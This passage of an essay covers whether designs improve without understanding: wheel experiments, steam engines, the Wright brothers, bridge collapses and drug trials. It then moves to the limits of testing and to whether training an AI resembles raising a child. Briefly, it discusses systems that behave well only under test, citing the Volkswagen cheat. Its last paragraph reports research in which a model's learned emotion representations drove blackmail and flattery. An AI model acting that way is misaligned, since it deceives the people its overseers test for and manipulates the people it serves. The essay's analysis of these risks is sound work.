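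The students did better than chance on the test, so Derex goes too far when he says in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that "They had no clue about why it works." They also didn't search at random. Olivier Morin, who wasn't involved in the study, pointed out in the same article that they avoided arrangements that would have harmed both acceleration and speed.

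### Inherited theories

In another 14 chains, students also wrote a short theory of the wheel for the next person. Speed rose about as quickly as before, and understanding again barely changed. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only 6 received one that covered both inertia and centre of mass. 15 received a theory about inertia only, 17 received one about centre of mass only, and 18 received something irrelevant.

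The theories did affect what people tried. Students who inherited a theory about inertia mostly built balanced wheels with the weights close in. They did better on the inertia questions than students without a theory, but worse on those about centre of mass. A theory about centre of mass had the opposite effect. This was probably because students never varied the factor their theory left out. Students who had no theory but happened to build only balanced wheels showed the same gap in understanding, which supports this explanation.

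In a 2025 follow-up, *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues gave 200 people either no theory or one of four, ranging from correct to misleading. None of the 40 people without a theory had worked out a correct one after five trials, whereas 45% of those given the correct theory wrote it down at the end. But 30% of those given the misleading theory repeated it, even though they had watched five timed runs and earned more for faster wheels. The correct theory helped people build a faster wheel on the final trial, and so did one that covered only inertia.

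Derex and colleagues give an example from aircraft engines. Early designers fixed the turbine blades to their disc too close to the part of the blade that sits in the hot exhaust. Heat spread into the disc, so manufacturers had to make it from a dense, expensive and less reliable steel. Almost ten years passed before anyone solved the problem by moving the fixing point further from the heat. Because the engines worked, nothing forced engineers to reconsider this arbitrary early choice.

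### The dispute over understanding

In Lyon, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a different test and found that understanding rose along with speed (*Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, 2021). The team reports in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that "no difference" was never the right answer in the original test. People who expected the three answers to be equally common would wrongly choose it about a third of the time, which could hide real knowledge. The Lyon team dropped that option, wrote longer tests of 24 questions, and added a control group who never worked with the wheel. In a later experiment, reported in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, people received only partial or degraded information from their predecessors,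 and understanding still rose with performance.

This undermines the claim that understanding stays flat, but it doesn't show that understanding caused the improvement. Someone who inherits a good wheel has a better example to learn from, so the wheel could improve first and understanding follow. Derex and Boyd, in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, had already written that they never claimed reasoning plays no part, only that a technology can get better without its users understanding it any better.

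*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) describes a third version, with 90 people in Gothenburg, that also dropped the "no difference" option. Wheels got faster over the generations. The speed of people's wheels was related to the quality of the theories they wrote, but not to their test scores. Raters scored the theories from 0 to 4. These scores rose over the first four generations and fell in the fifth, probably because people in that generation knew that nobody would read what they wrote.

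Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test measured the wrong thing, because people had practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them. They also doubt that any version of the task can show how early humans came to make bows and boats. Participants moved sliders on a screen instead of handling a wheel, had all learned some physics at school, and could only adjust a design that somebody else had invented. These are good reasons not to draw conclusions about the Stone Age, but they matter less for the narrower question of whether a design can improve faster than its makers' understanding of it.

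To answer that question, it is better to control how much there is to understand than to measure what people have understood. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex did this in two experiments with 900 people, reported in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*. One group adjusted a simulated wheel and watched it roll. A second group set four unlabelled sliders that earned the same payoffs as the wheel. The rest also used sliders, but the researchers shuffled the payoffs among the settings at random, so there was no pattern to discover.

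Payoffs rose from one generation to the next in all three groups. In the first experiment, they rose by about 1.3 pence per generation even with shuffled payoffs, where the best setting earned 40 pence, so keeping lucky finds was enough to produce some improvement. Having a pattern to learn also helped a good deal. People with unshuffled sliders earned about 11 pence more per trial than those with shuffled ones, partly because many began with a symmetrical arrangement, which happens to suit the wheel. In the second experiment, Saral and colleagues removed this head start, and the advantage fell to about 4 pence and came mainly in the first three generations. After that, people were close to the best settings, but the settings around these earned nothing, and people's rough idea of the pattern wasn't enough for them to pick out the best ones. Knowing that the task was about a wheel didn't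 raise earnings in either experiment.

Part of the disagreement is about words. In *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, Heyes argues that Osiurak's side has not made clear how technical reasoning differs from other reasoning, and that the other side has not explained what goes on in the mind of someone who copies. The two sides also disagree about how much a rough, partial idea of the wheel contributes, though neither thinks the participants had a full mechanical theory of it.

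### Hadza bow-makers

The Hadza of northern Tanzania provide evidence from a real technology, the hunting bow. Over 95% of Hadza men own one, and bow hunting supplies most of the meat they eat. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* describes how Jacob Harris and Brian Wood lived with Hadza hunters for several months and interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. They asked how small changes to a bow, such as making it harder to draw or widening the gap between the string and the bow, would affect its noise or the arrow's speed. A wider gap leaves the string less distance over which to push the arrow.

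Harris, Robert Boyd and Wood compared the answers with engineering research and published the results in 2021. The bow-makers understood some of the mechanical trade-offs but not others, and some features of their bows seemed to follow custom. Hadza boys start making toy bows at about three, but older men did no better than younger ones, so decades of practice apparently didn't help them understand better how a bow works.

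An interview can miss a craftsman's practical knowledge. A man might give the wrong answer about the string and still notice at once that a bow is strung badly. Boyd also co-authored Derex's wheel experiment, so the two studies don't come from opposing groups of researchers. Harris told ASU News that the two explanations could both be true, since some features of the bows were more closely associated with causal knowledge than others.

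### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Adjusting a design eventually stops improving it. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (Derex, 2022) gives the example of a spear sharpened with the teeth. Biting crushes and dampens the wood, so no amount of skill will make the point very sharp. A stone flake cuts the fibres cleanly, and heat then hardens them. Using a new physical effect raises the limit on how good the tool can get and gives its maker more to adjust. Steam engines improved through both adjustments and new physical effects, though for well over a century nobody had a correct account of how heat becomes work.

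Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built his first successful engine in 1712 to pump water out of a coal mine. Steam filled a cylinder below a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the near-vacuum. Natural philosophers had known for decades that air exerts pressure, so the design had some science behind it. But the engine turned less than 1% of the coal's energy into work, and nobody knew how much was possible.

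The engineer John Smeaton improved Newcomen's steam engine by measurement. Around 1770 he built a small test engine and changed one thing at a time, such as the load or the amount of cold water, while recording the effect. Engineers compared engines by their "duty", the pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot on a bushel of coal. Smeaton had found that 15 engines near Newcastle averaged about 5.6 million. In 1772 he built an engine with the best proportions from his tests, and it reached about 9.5 million. He had no new theory, and his engine used the same physical effects as Newcomen's.

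James Watt went further because he worked out where the heat was going. While repairing a model Newcomen engine in Glasgow, he noticed how much steam it used and measured how much heat steam carries. He realised that the cold water chilled the cylinder on every stroke, so the next charge of steam was wasted reheating it. In 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. His engines used about a third as much coal as an ordinary Newcomen engine. Watt understood the cause of this one fault well enough to fix it, but he did not have a theory of heat engines.

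Mine engineers in Cornwall made the next large gains. From 1811 they published monthly reports of the duty and main features of each other's engines, so everyone could see which designs did best. By the early 1840s the average duty had roughly tripled. They found, for example, that high-pressure steam saved fuel if the engineer shut it off early in the stroke and let it expand, but they disagreed about why.

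The French engineer Sadi Carnot had published the beginnings of an answer in 1824, though he still thought of heat as a fluid that engines don't use up. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson corrected this around 1850. In its modern form, Carnot's result is that no engine can turn more than a share

*η* = 1 − *T*cold/*T*hot

of its heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in steam at 100 °C (373 K) and condenses it at 40 °C (313 K) can't exceed 16%. With steam at 150 °C, the limit rises to 26%. This helps to explain the success of high-pressure steam, which is hotter. It also ruled out a hope that inventors had pursued for years, that replacing water with alcohol or ether would get round the limit, because the formula contains only temperatures. No number of trials with steam could have established that for liquids nobody had tried.

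Theory could also lead to a new machine. Rudolf Diesel knew from Carnot's theory that engines could be much more efficient, and in the 1890s he set out to build one that came close to Carnot's limit. His first designs didn't work, and he needed years of trials in the workshop to improve them. By 1897 he had an engine that turned about 26% of its fuel's energy into work, far more than the steam engines of the time.

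### The Wright brothers' tables

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Ohio, also depended on measured regularities, and their early trouble came from trusting other people's. To work out the size of a wing, they used the formula

*L* = *k* × *S* × *V*² × *C*,

where *L* is the lift in pounds, *S* the wing's area in square feet and *V* the air speed in miles per hour. *C* is a number that depends on the shape of the wing and its angle to the wind, and *k* is the pressure of moving air on a flat plate. They took *C* from a table by the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal. For *k* they used the accepted value of 0.005, which engineers had been copying since Smeaton published it in 1759.

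The glider the Wright brothers tested in 1901 produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. From their own flights they estimated that *k*, the air pressure coefficient in the lift equation, was nearer 0.0033 than the accepted 0.005. A wing of 290 square feet at 20 miles an hour, with a lift coefficient *C* of 0.5, should lift 290 pounds with the old value but only 191 with the new one. Lilienthal's table of lift coefficients was reasonably accurate, but only for wings shaped like his. The Wrights' wing had a different shape, and the table had no theory behind it that they could have used to adjust the numbers.

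That autumn they built a wind tunnel from a wooden box six feet long, with a fan at one end. They tried as many as 200 small model wings and measured several dozen of them systematically. Their balance, made from hacksaw blades and bicycle-spoke wire, compared the lift on each wing with the wind's pressure on flat plates, so a change in wind speed affected both and didn't distort the reading. Within a few weeks they had the best tables of lift and drag in the world.

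The tables showed that long, narrow wings did better than short, deep ones. The wings of the brothers' 1901 glider had been about three times as long as they were deep, and for the next glider they raised that ratio to about six. The new glider flew much as they had calculated, and they made hundreds of glides in it. They also used the tables to design propellers, which they thought of as wings moving in a circle. On 17 December 1903 their powered machine flew 852 feet in 59 seconds.

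Between 1902 and 1906, Martin Kutta in Germany and Nikolai Zhukovsky in Russia worked out how to calculate the lift on an idealised, infinitely long wing. Ludwig Prandtl published a theory of real wings towards the end of the First World War. It showed that air slipping round the wingtips causes drag, and that doubling the ratio of a wing's length to its depth halves this drag for the same lift per square foot. The Wrights had found that long wings worked better without knowing this, but designers who had Prandtl's equation could estimate the benefit for a wing that nobody had yet built or tested in a wind tunnel.

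### When trial and error works

All these makers found out quickly how well they had done. A run of the wheel took less than half a minute, a hunter sees at once where the arrow went, and the Cornish engineers had new figures every month. They also measured something very close to what they wanted, whether that was speed, coal saved or pounds of lift. Physicians practised bloodletting for some two thousand years with neither advantage. Many patients recover or die whether or not they are bled, so a doctor couldn't tell from a few cases whether bleeding had helped. In the 1830s, Pierre Louis finally compared groups of pneumonia patients in Paris and found much less benefit than his colleagues expected.

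The makers also survived most of their failures, since a badly weighted wheel just doesn't move and a wasteful engine only costs money. Lilienthal died in 1896 when his glider stalled, so the Wrights practised low over soft sand. When failures were deadly, people became less willing to learn from them one at a time. Exploding boilers on American steamboats had killed hundreds of people by the 1830s, and the government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers exploded. Its researchers burst boilers on purpose and ruled out a popular theory that red-hot metal turned the water into explosive gas.

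Bringing up a child meets these conditions only in part. A father learns within minutes whether he has calmed his daughter, but he waits twenty years to see what sort of adult she becomes, and he can't start again with the same child. Makers of AI systems can test many versions quickly. They often have a clear measure of competence, such as the share of problems a system solves, but they have no such measure of good character.

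## What testing can establish without a theory

A Cornish mine engineer could show from his monthly figures that a change had saved coal, even if he couldn't explain why. But those figures covered only work the engine had already done. Anyone who depends on a machine, a medicine or a person also needs to know how it will behave in the future, perhaps in untried conditions. Without a theory, the only grounds for confidence are past trials, and statisticians can calculate how much confidence they justify.

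### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and its makers try it *n* times without a failure. The chance that one trial goes well is 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* that would give such a record only a 5% chance:

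(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the failure rate were any higher than this, the trials would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors' attention in 1983, in a paper called "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied it to published reports on keyhole surgery. None of the surgeons had reported damaging a major blood vessel so badly that the patient lost a limb or died. Yet the largest set of operations was compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000, and the smallest with a risk as high as 12 in 100.

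A product that gets through 3,000 trials without failing could still have a failure rate as high as 1 in 1,000. That may be good enough for a garden tool, but if people use the product a million times a day, it could mean up to 1,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the makers would need three million trials without a failure.

These are worst cases, and the true rate is probably lower. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson suggest 2/(5*n*) as a single best estimate after *n* clean trials. For 3,000 clean trials, that is 1 failure in 7,500 uses. The rate could also be zero, but no number of clean trials can prove that.

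The rule assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. Suppose 2% of real uses are of a kind that never came up in the trials, and the machine fails in half of them. It will then fail in 1% of all uses, ten times the limit that 3,000 clean trials seemed to guarantee. Running more trials of the same kind would increase its makers' confidence without revealing these failures.

The rule also holds only if the thing behaves the same way in trials as in use. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as American rules allowed. Inspectors could have repeated the laboratory test 3,000 times without finding anything wrong. The difference became known after researchers at West Virginia University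 measured exhaust on the road.

Both assumptions are doubtful in tests of good character. A person may behave well only when watched, and tests of an AI system that has never held power can't sample what it will do when it first has some.

### Failures too rare to test for

In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered programs that control things like aircraft and nuclear reactors. Designers of such systems may aim for a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A program that met this standard would run for ten billion hours on average, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear. By the rule of three, 95% confidence that the program meets the standard requires three billion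 flights without a failure, which would take 10,000 copies about 342 years.

One way engineers hoped to shorten testing was to fix each bug as it appeared, measure how fast the failure rate fell, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% after six fixes. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but testers would have to wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd bug to appear.

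Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take the majority answer. If each version gave a wrong answer once in a million runs, and they failed independently, two would be wrong together only about three times in a trillion runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Joint failures can also be too rare to show up in testing but still too common for the system to be safe. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, engineers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see it happen.

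Butler and Finelli concluded that a choice between voting and formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification) must rest on "extrapolation or nonexperimental reasoning". Unlike testing, a proof covers inputs that nobody has tried, but it rules out only the failures that the specification describes.

Their result doesn't apply to every program. They calculated that testers would need about 16 days to check a program that receives one input a month, if each test took a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one useful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that the reliability levels anyone can claim on scientific grounds are fairly modest.

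Nobody expects parents to meet anything like the standard for aircraft. A badly brought-up person is only one person, whereas every copy of a faulty program has the same fault.

### Bridges that outgrew their record

An engineer who enlarges a successful design is also extrapolating. In the 1970s Paul Sibly, a doctoral student at the University of London, and his supervisor A. C. Walker looked for patterns in structural accidents. They examined 143, according to Brady, an engineer who investigates structural failures. Several famous collapses seemed to follow the same pattern, in which engineers kept extending a well-established type of bridge until one fell down. Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian at Duke University, took up their work and retold these cases in American Scientist (2004).

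The Dee Bridge in Britain carried a railway on cast-iron girders braced with wrought iron. Its spans, at nearly 100 feet, were the longest of their type. The government inspector disliked the design but approved it in 1846, apparently because so many similar bridges seemed to be doing well. The bridge collapsed the next year, just after workers had added a load of gravel. The girders had buckled sideways and twisted, and the bracing meant to make them safer had added to their load.

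The Tay Bridge in Scotland fell in a storm in 1879 with a train and 75 passengers on it. Its designer had allowed for barely a fifth of the wind force it might have faced that night. In 1907 the Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction, and only 11 of the 86 workers on it survived. Its 1,800-foot span would have exceeded the 1,710-foot span of Scotland's Forth Bridge, then the longest of that type, according to Griggs in *Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907*. The parts most compressed by the bridge's own weight buckled. The company's chief engineer had never worked on a bridge longer than about 300 feet, as a case study from UNC Charlotte notes, and the eminent consultant the company hired never visited the site.

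Sibly and Walker thought these engineers had followed the accepted methods but unwittingly introduced "a new type of behaviour". An effect that hardly mattered in small bridges became the most important one as the bridges grew. By then, engineers had forgotten the assumptions behind the methods, and therefore the limits within which the methods were valid.

### How the Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell

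The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State, opened in July 1940. Its main span was 2,800 feet long but only 39 feet wide, a ratio of 72 to 1. According to Brady, this was more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge in New York, and each foot of deck weighed less than a fifth as much. Drivers called the bridge "Galloping Gertie" because the deck rose and fell in waves. Engineers had correctly worked out that these waves would not keep growing.

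On 7 November the wind reached 42 miles an hour. The deck had been moving up and down, but it suddenly began to twist, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*. It tilted 45 degrees one way and then the other, 12 times a minute. About an hour later the middle of the bridge fell into the water.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge* gives a simple model of the twisting. Let *θ* be the angle of the deck, *θ*′ the rate at which it changes, and *θ*″ the rate at which *θ*′ changes. Then

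*θ*″ + (*b* − *a*)*θ*′ + *ω*²*θ* = 0.

Here *ω* depends on how fast the deck naturally twists back and forth, and *b* is its damping, the tendency of friction and other losses to bring it to rest. The wind's contribution, *a*, depends on its speed. The solution is approximately

*θ* = *A*eᵏᵗ cos(*ωt* − *φ*), where *k* = (*a* − *b*)/2,

and *A* and *φ* depend on how the motion starts.

In a light wind *a* is negative, so the wind helps to steady the deck. As the wind strengthens, *a* rises, and on this bridge it exceeded *b* once the wind reached about 40 miles an hour. At that point *k* changes from negative to positive, and a twist that would have died away grows instead. If *k* is −0.005 per second, the twist halves about every two minutes, and if *k* is +0.005, it doubles in the same time.

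Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015), in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*, explain that as the twisting grew, the wind amplified it more, partly by forming large whirls of air above and below the deck. Many physics textbooks used to blame resonance, in which gusts arrive in time with a structure's natural motion, as when someone pushes a child on a swing, but the wind that morning was fairly steady. Engineers still disagree about some of the details, according to the *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* by the state's transport department (WSDOT).

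Four months of safe crossings could not have revealed this danger. Measurements in light winds would have been misleading, because they would have shown the wind making the deck steadier. The bridge's designer, Leon Moisseiff, followed the accepted theory, which covered how the cables and deck carry a load but not how wind can make a deck oscillate. Earlier experience would have been more useful to him. Wind had damaged or destroyed several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, and John Roebling had stiffened the Brooklyn Bridge against it. The collapse is therefore evidence against relying on an incomplete theory as well as against relying on a good record. Afterwards, engineers improved the theory and did more testing. WSDOT reports that the American government now requires wind-tunnel tests for every bridge it helps to pay for.

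### How much the bridges prove

Sibly and Walker's cases are dramatic but not typical. *Analysis of Recent Bridge Failures in the United States* (2003) covers more than 500 failures between 1989 and 2000. Floods and erosion around the foundations caused almost 53% of them, and overloading and collisions caused another 20%. Even among the famous cases, the Tay Bridge fits their pattern poorly, since its spans were no longer than others of the time and the official inquiry found it badly built and maintained.

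A list of collapses also leaves out the enlarged designs that worked. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the record for the longest span, and it is still standing. To judge how risky it is to extend a design, someone would have to count the successes as well.

Petroski also took seriously a pattern in the dates. The collapses happened about 30 years apart, in 1847, 1879, 1907 and 1940, and two more bridges, in Wales and Australia, fell during construction in 1970. Sibly and Walker offered the pattern only as a point for discussion, but in 1993 Petroski predicted another major failure around 2000, probably of a cable-stayed bridge, a type in which straight cables run from the towers to the deck. When no such failure happened, he suggested that two new footbridges fitted the pattern, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London, both of which had to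 close because they swayed. Neither collapsed, and a pattern that can be made to fit such different cases afterwards isn't much use for prediction.

The footbridges show how a test can miss a problem. Before the Solferino bridge opened in 1999, 150 people danced on it to a beat meant to expose any dangerous vibration. It still swayed the day it opened. Footbridge designers had allowed for the downward force of people's steps but not for the small sideways push of each step. When the bridge began to move sideways, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it move more.

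Petroski didn't think better theories would end such failures. In a 2006 article for the American Institute of Steel Construction, he blamed the complacency that follows a long run of success. Engineers with a good theory can still forget its limits, as the designers of suspension bridges did.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Medicine provides the best case for relying on tests, because it would have been cruel to withhold drugs such as ether, aspirin and lithium until someone had a theory of them. In 1846 William Morton used ether to make a patient in Boston unconscious for an operation. Researchers have since found many of the proteins that general anaesthetics act on, but they still can't fully explain how the drugs cause unconsciousness. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and John Vane worked out how it relieves pain only in 1971. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported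 in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania. Trials later confirmed that it steadies people's moods, but nobody is sure why.

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used such examples to defend medical AI systems that nobody can explain. Structural engineers can usually explain why a bridge will stand, because they know most of the causes involved. Doctors know much less about the body, so London argued that good trials are often more trustworthy than the theories meant to explain their results. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which advises doctors against straightforward use of such systems, calls this the best objection to its position.

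London's most persuasive evidence is about treatments that had a plausible theory but turned out badly. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscles beneath it, on the theory that taking out more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well. In another trial, researchers tried to protect people at high risk of lung cancer by giving them beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped the trial early because cancer and death were more common among people taking the supplements. About half of the drugs that reach the last major stage of trials fail there, although most have a reasonable theory behind them.

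London concluded that accuracy can matter more than explanation, provided that researchers have tested a system on the particular task it will perform. That condition matters in one of his examples, a neural network described by Rich Caruana and colleagues that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated people with asthma as lower risk than other patients. In the training records, they had died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. London says that the network's predictions were accurate for patients under normal treatment. But if a hospital used it to decide who could do without intensive care, asthma patients would lose the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

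Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on this dispute and found no consensus. One objection to London is that drug trial results usually carry over to other hospitals, whereas an AI system can fail in another hospital in the same city. For instance, a system for detecting eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but in a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many of the photographs because they were too poorly lit. Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors who know what data the developers used can anticipate such problems, even without an explanation of each decision. They add that a convincing explanation can accompany a wrong answer.

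That reply works for a system with one narrow job whose answers doctors can check. The reply is harder to apply to good character, because nobody can list every situation in which a person or an AI system will need it.

### Thalidomide and what trials assume

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Rats and mice had survived enormous doses, and the company advertised the drug as exceptionally safe. Many pregnant women took it for sleeplessness or morning sickness. By the time Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961, it had harmed about 10,000 babies, many of whom were born with short or missing limbs. The danger is greatest between about 20 and 36 days after conception, so even a very large trial in people who weren't pregnant would not have revealed it.

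Someone who agrees with London could fairly answer that thalidomide had not had proper trials, so the remedy was better testing. The US Congress took this view in 1962, when it required companies to prove with controlled studies that their drugs worked, but not to explain how they worked.

But testers also have to decide which subjects to test and what to look for, and knowing the mechanism can help them choose. Mouse and rat embryos are much less sensitive to thalidomide than human embryos. In 2010 Takumi Ito, Hiroshi Handa and colleagues identified the protein cereblon as the drug's target, and later research traced part of the difference between species to a small variation in that protein. Someone who had known this in 1957 would not have relied on mice. Without that knowledge, the safest course would have been to test several species, including rabbits, in which thalidomide does cause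 malformations.

Even a well-designed trial can miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has a 74% chance of including no cases. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug.

Drug trials have one advantage over tests of character, because a drug has the same chemistry in a trial as at home. But the patients may be different. Trials often exclude people who are pregnant, very old or seriously ill with something else, so doctors have to judge whether the results apply to them. With lithium, some knowledge of mechanism helps. The kidneys remove lithium from the blood, and a dangerous level is not far above a useful one. Doctors therefore know to take extra care with patients who have weak kidneys or who take ibuprofen, which can slow this removal, and they check the level with regular blood tests.

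## Whether training an AI resembles raising a child

People often trust others in situations where nobody has tested them. Parents leave a baby with a teenager from down the road, and patients let a surgeon they met that morning operate on them. They can do this partly because they know roughly how people turn out after an ordinary upbringing. Premise 4 of the argument from parenting is that the maker of an artificial mind is in the same position as a parent in the respects that matter. If that is true, an AI system with a good upbringing might deserve similar trust.

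### The detached lever

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AI, argued against this idea in 2008 in *Detached Lever Fallacy*, an essay now on the website Read the Sequences. He starts with a scene from an old science fiction programme, which he had only heard about. The heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. Their captain pries off the lever that makes this happen and takes it to his own ship, which can then do the same. In reality the lever would be useless without the machinery behind it.

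Yudkowsky thinks that people who want to raise an AI in a loving family are overlooking what upbringing depends on. Affection and firm rules affect a human child by acting on machinery that natural selection took millions of years to build. People overlook this machinery because they can't see it and because every child has it. Upbringing is visible and differs from home to home, so it seems to be all that determines how a child turns out.

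Yudkowsky next argues that responding to an environment takes more design than having a fixed trait. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has thick fur, because it must also sense the cold and link that sense to fur growth. Someone who moves the animal to a cold place and watches the fur grow may think the cold alone caused it. Similarly, a child who becomes kind when treated kindly must already have something that recognises kindness and something that turns it into character. Yudkowsky suggests trying to raise a fish as a Mormon to see how much a human child contributes.

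The argument is that parents choose how to treat a child, but evolution determined how that treatment shapes the child's character. Everything people know about child-rearing, including what they have learned from twins and adopted children, comes from comparing different treatments while the way children respond to them stays roughly the same. An AI system responds in some other way, so no amount of experience with children can show what kind treatment would do to it, and it might do nothing. Yudkowsky's example is a machine that wants only to make paperclips, which would still want only that after a loving childhood.

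He concludes that upbringing doesn't save the engineer any work, because anyone able to build a system that becomes kind when people treat it kindly could more easily build one that is kind however they treat it. A faithful copy of human development would also include things nobody wants, such as lasting resentment over low status and a habit of misbehaving to find out where the limits are. He would have the AI ask about the limits instead.

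This is a strong objection to inferring good character from good treatment alone. It doesn't show that treatment has no effect on AI systems, because the effect depends on what *g* is, and in 2008 nobody had built a system anything like today's.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave a shorter version in *Can't we just train it to act like a human?* (2025), on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that a little kindness and some lectures on the golden rule won't give an AI human morality, because both kind and cruel children draw on drives that an AI may lack. Their main example is the failed Soviet attempt to produce a selfless "New Soviet Man". They attribute the failure to human nature being less malleable than the planners thought.

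The Soviet example is weak evidence. Nobody ran a controlled comparison, and shortages and fear gave Soviet citizens good reasons to look after themselves whatever they had learned at school. If Soviet children resisted their training because they were born with human wants, a system without those wants might resist less. Selflessness might then be easier to instil in it, but so might almost any other trait, including harmful ones.

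### McCarthy's well-designed child

John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", asked what a designer would have to build into a machine before it could learn as a child does. McCarthy (2008) complained that people who proposed child machines in the 1950s had ignored this question and apparently assumed a blank slate. Turing had at least said he hoped for "rather little mechanism".

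McCarthy thought a blank slate would learn far too slowly. He wrote in *The Well-Designed Child* (1997) that what children learn about the world rests on the mental structure they are born with. For instance, they are probably built to interpret what they see as objects that still exist when out of sight. His 2007 slides for a talk with the same title list what he wanted in a robot child. It should distinguish appearance from reality, see motion as continuous, and recognise the parts of an object. It should expect things of one kind, such as lemons, to share properties it hasn't discovered yet. It should also be curious, be able to examine its own thinking, and work backwards from a goal to the steps it requires.

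McCarthy took one of his tests from Spelke's research on infants. Two-month-old babies watched one object go behind a screen and another come out the other side, timed as if the first had hit it. Once the babies were bored, the experimenters took the screen away. Sometimes the first object then hit the second, and sometimes it stopped short and the second moved anyway. The babies looked longer when it stopped short, as if they had assumed a collision behind the screen. Babies who hadn't seen the earlier events looked equally long at both. McCarthy challenged AI researchers to build a robot baby that could do this "honestly". It could start out knowing about collisions and hidden objects, but it would have to combine the two by itself.

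McCarthy said in 2007 that he didn't think anyone had made a system that could work out from a blank slate that the world contains solid objects, but that has since changed. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta reported on a network that had learned to predict missing parts of ordinary videos. Nobody had built in the idea of an object, yet the network's predictions were less accurate when an object impossibly vanished than when events were normal. Infants similarly look longer at impossible events. A designer may therefore need to supply less than McCarthy thought, at least to make a system competent.

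His list is almost entirely about competence, though. He wanted the robot child to recognise that people have purposes, that it can influence them and that it should sometimes fear them, but a child could know all of this and not care what happens to anyone.

### What a network can pick up from human writing

In 2008 Yudkowsky asked whether programmers would really write, line by line, the code that makes an AI resent its makers. Programmers no longer have to write such code by hand. Pre-training adjusts a language model until it predicts human writing well, and human writing is full of people who repay kindness, sulk after an insult or forgive an old enemy. Learning how an insulted character is likely to answer reduces the model's prediction errors. In Yudkowsky's terms, the text records which levers people pulled and what happened next, billions of times over. Training on it could make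 *g* resemble *f*, at least in the situations people write about.

Something like this has already happened with the meanings of words. Yudkowsky's essay mocks programs that stored facts such as "apple is a fruit" but contained nothing that gave the word "apple" meaning. Today's language models can say whether an apple would fit in a teacup or survive a fall from a table, although nobody entered those facts, because they built some kind of machinery for apples from text alone.

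Emotions may be another case. In April 2026 Anthropic published research on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Hinton Called for Maternal Instincts in AI; They're Ready for Testing* (2026), a press release from the company Zenodelic, the research showed that representations of emotions had formed spontaneously in the model and influenced its behaviour. That behaviour included blackmail and flattery. People write about spite as well as kindness, so a network that learns human responses from text won't learn only the good ones.

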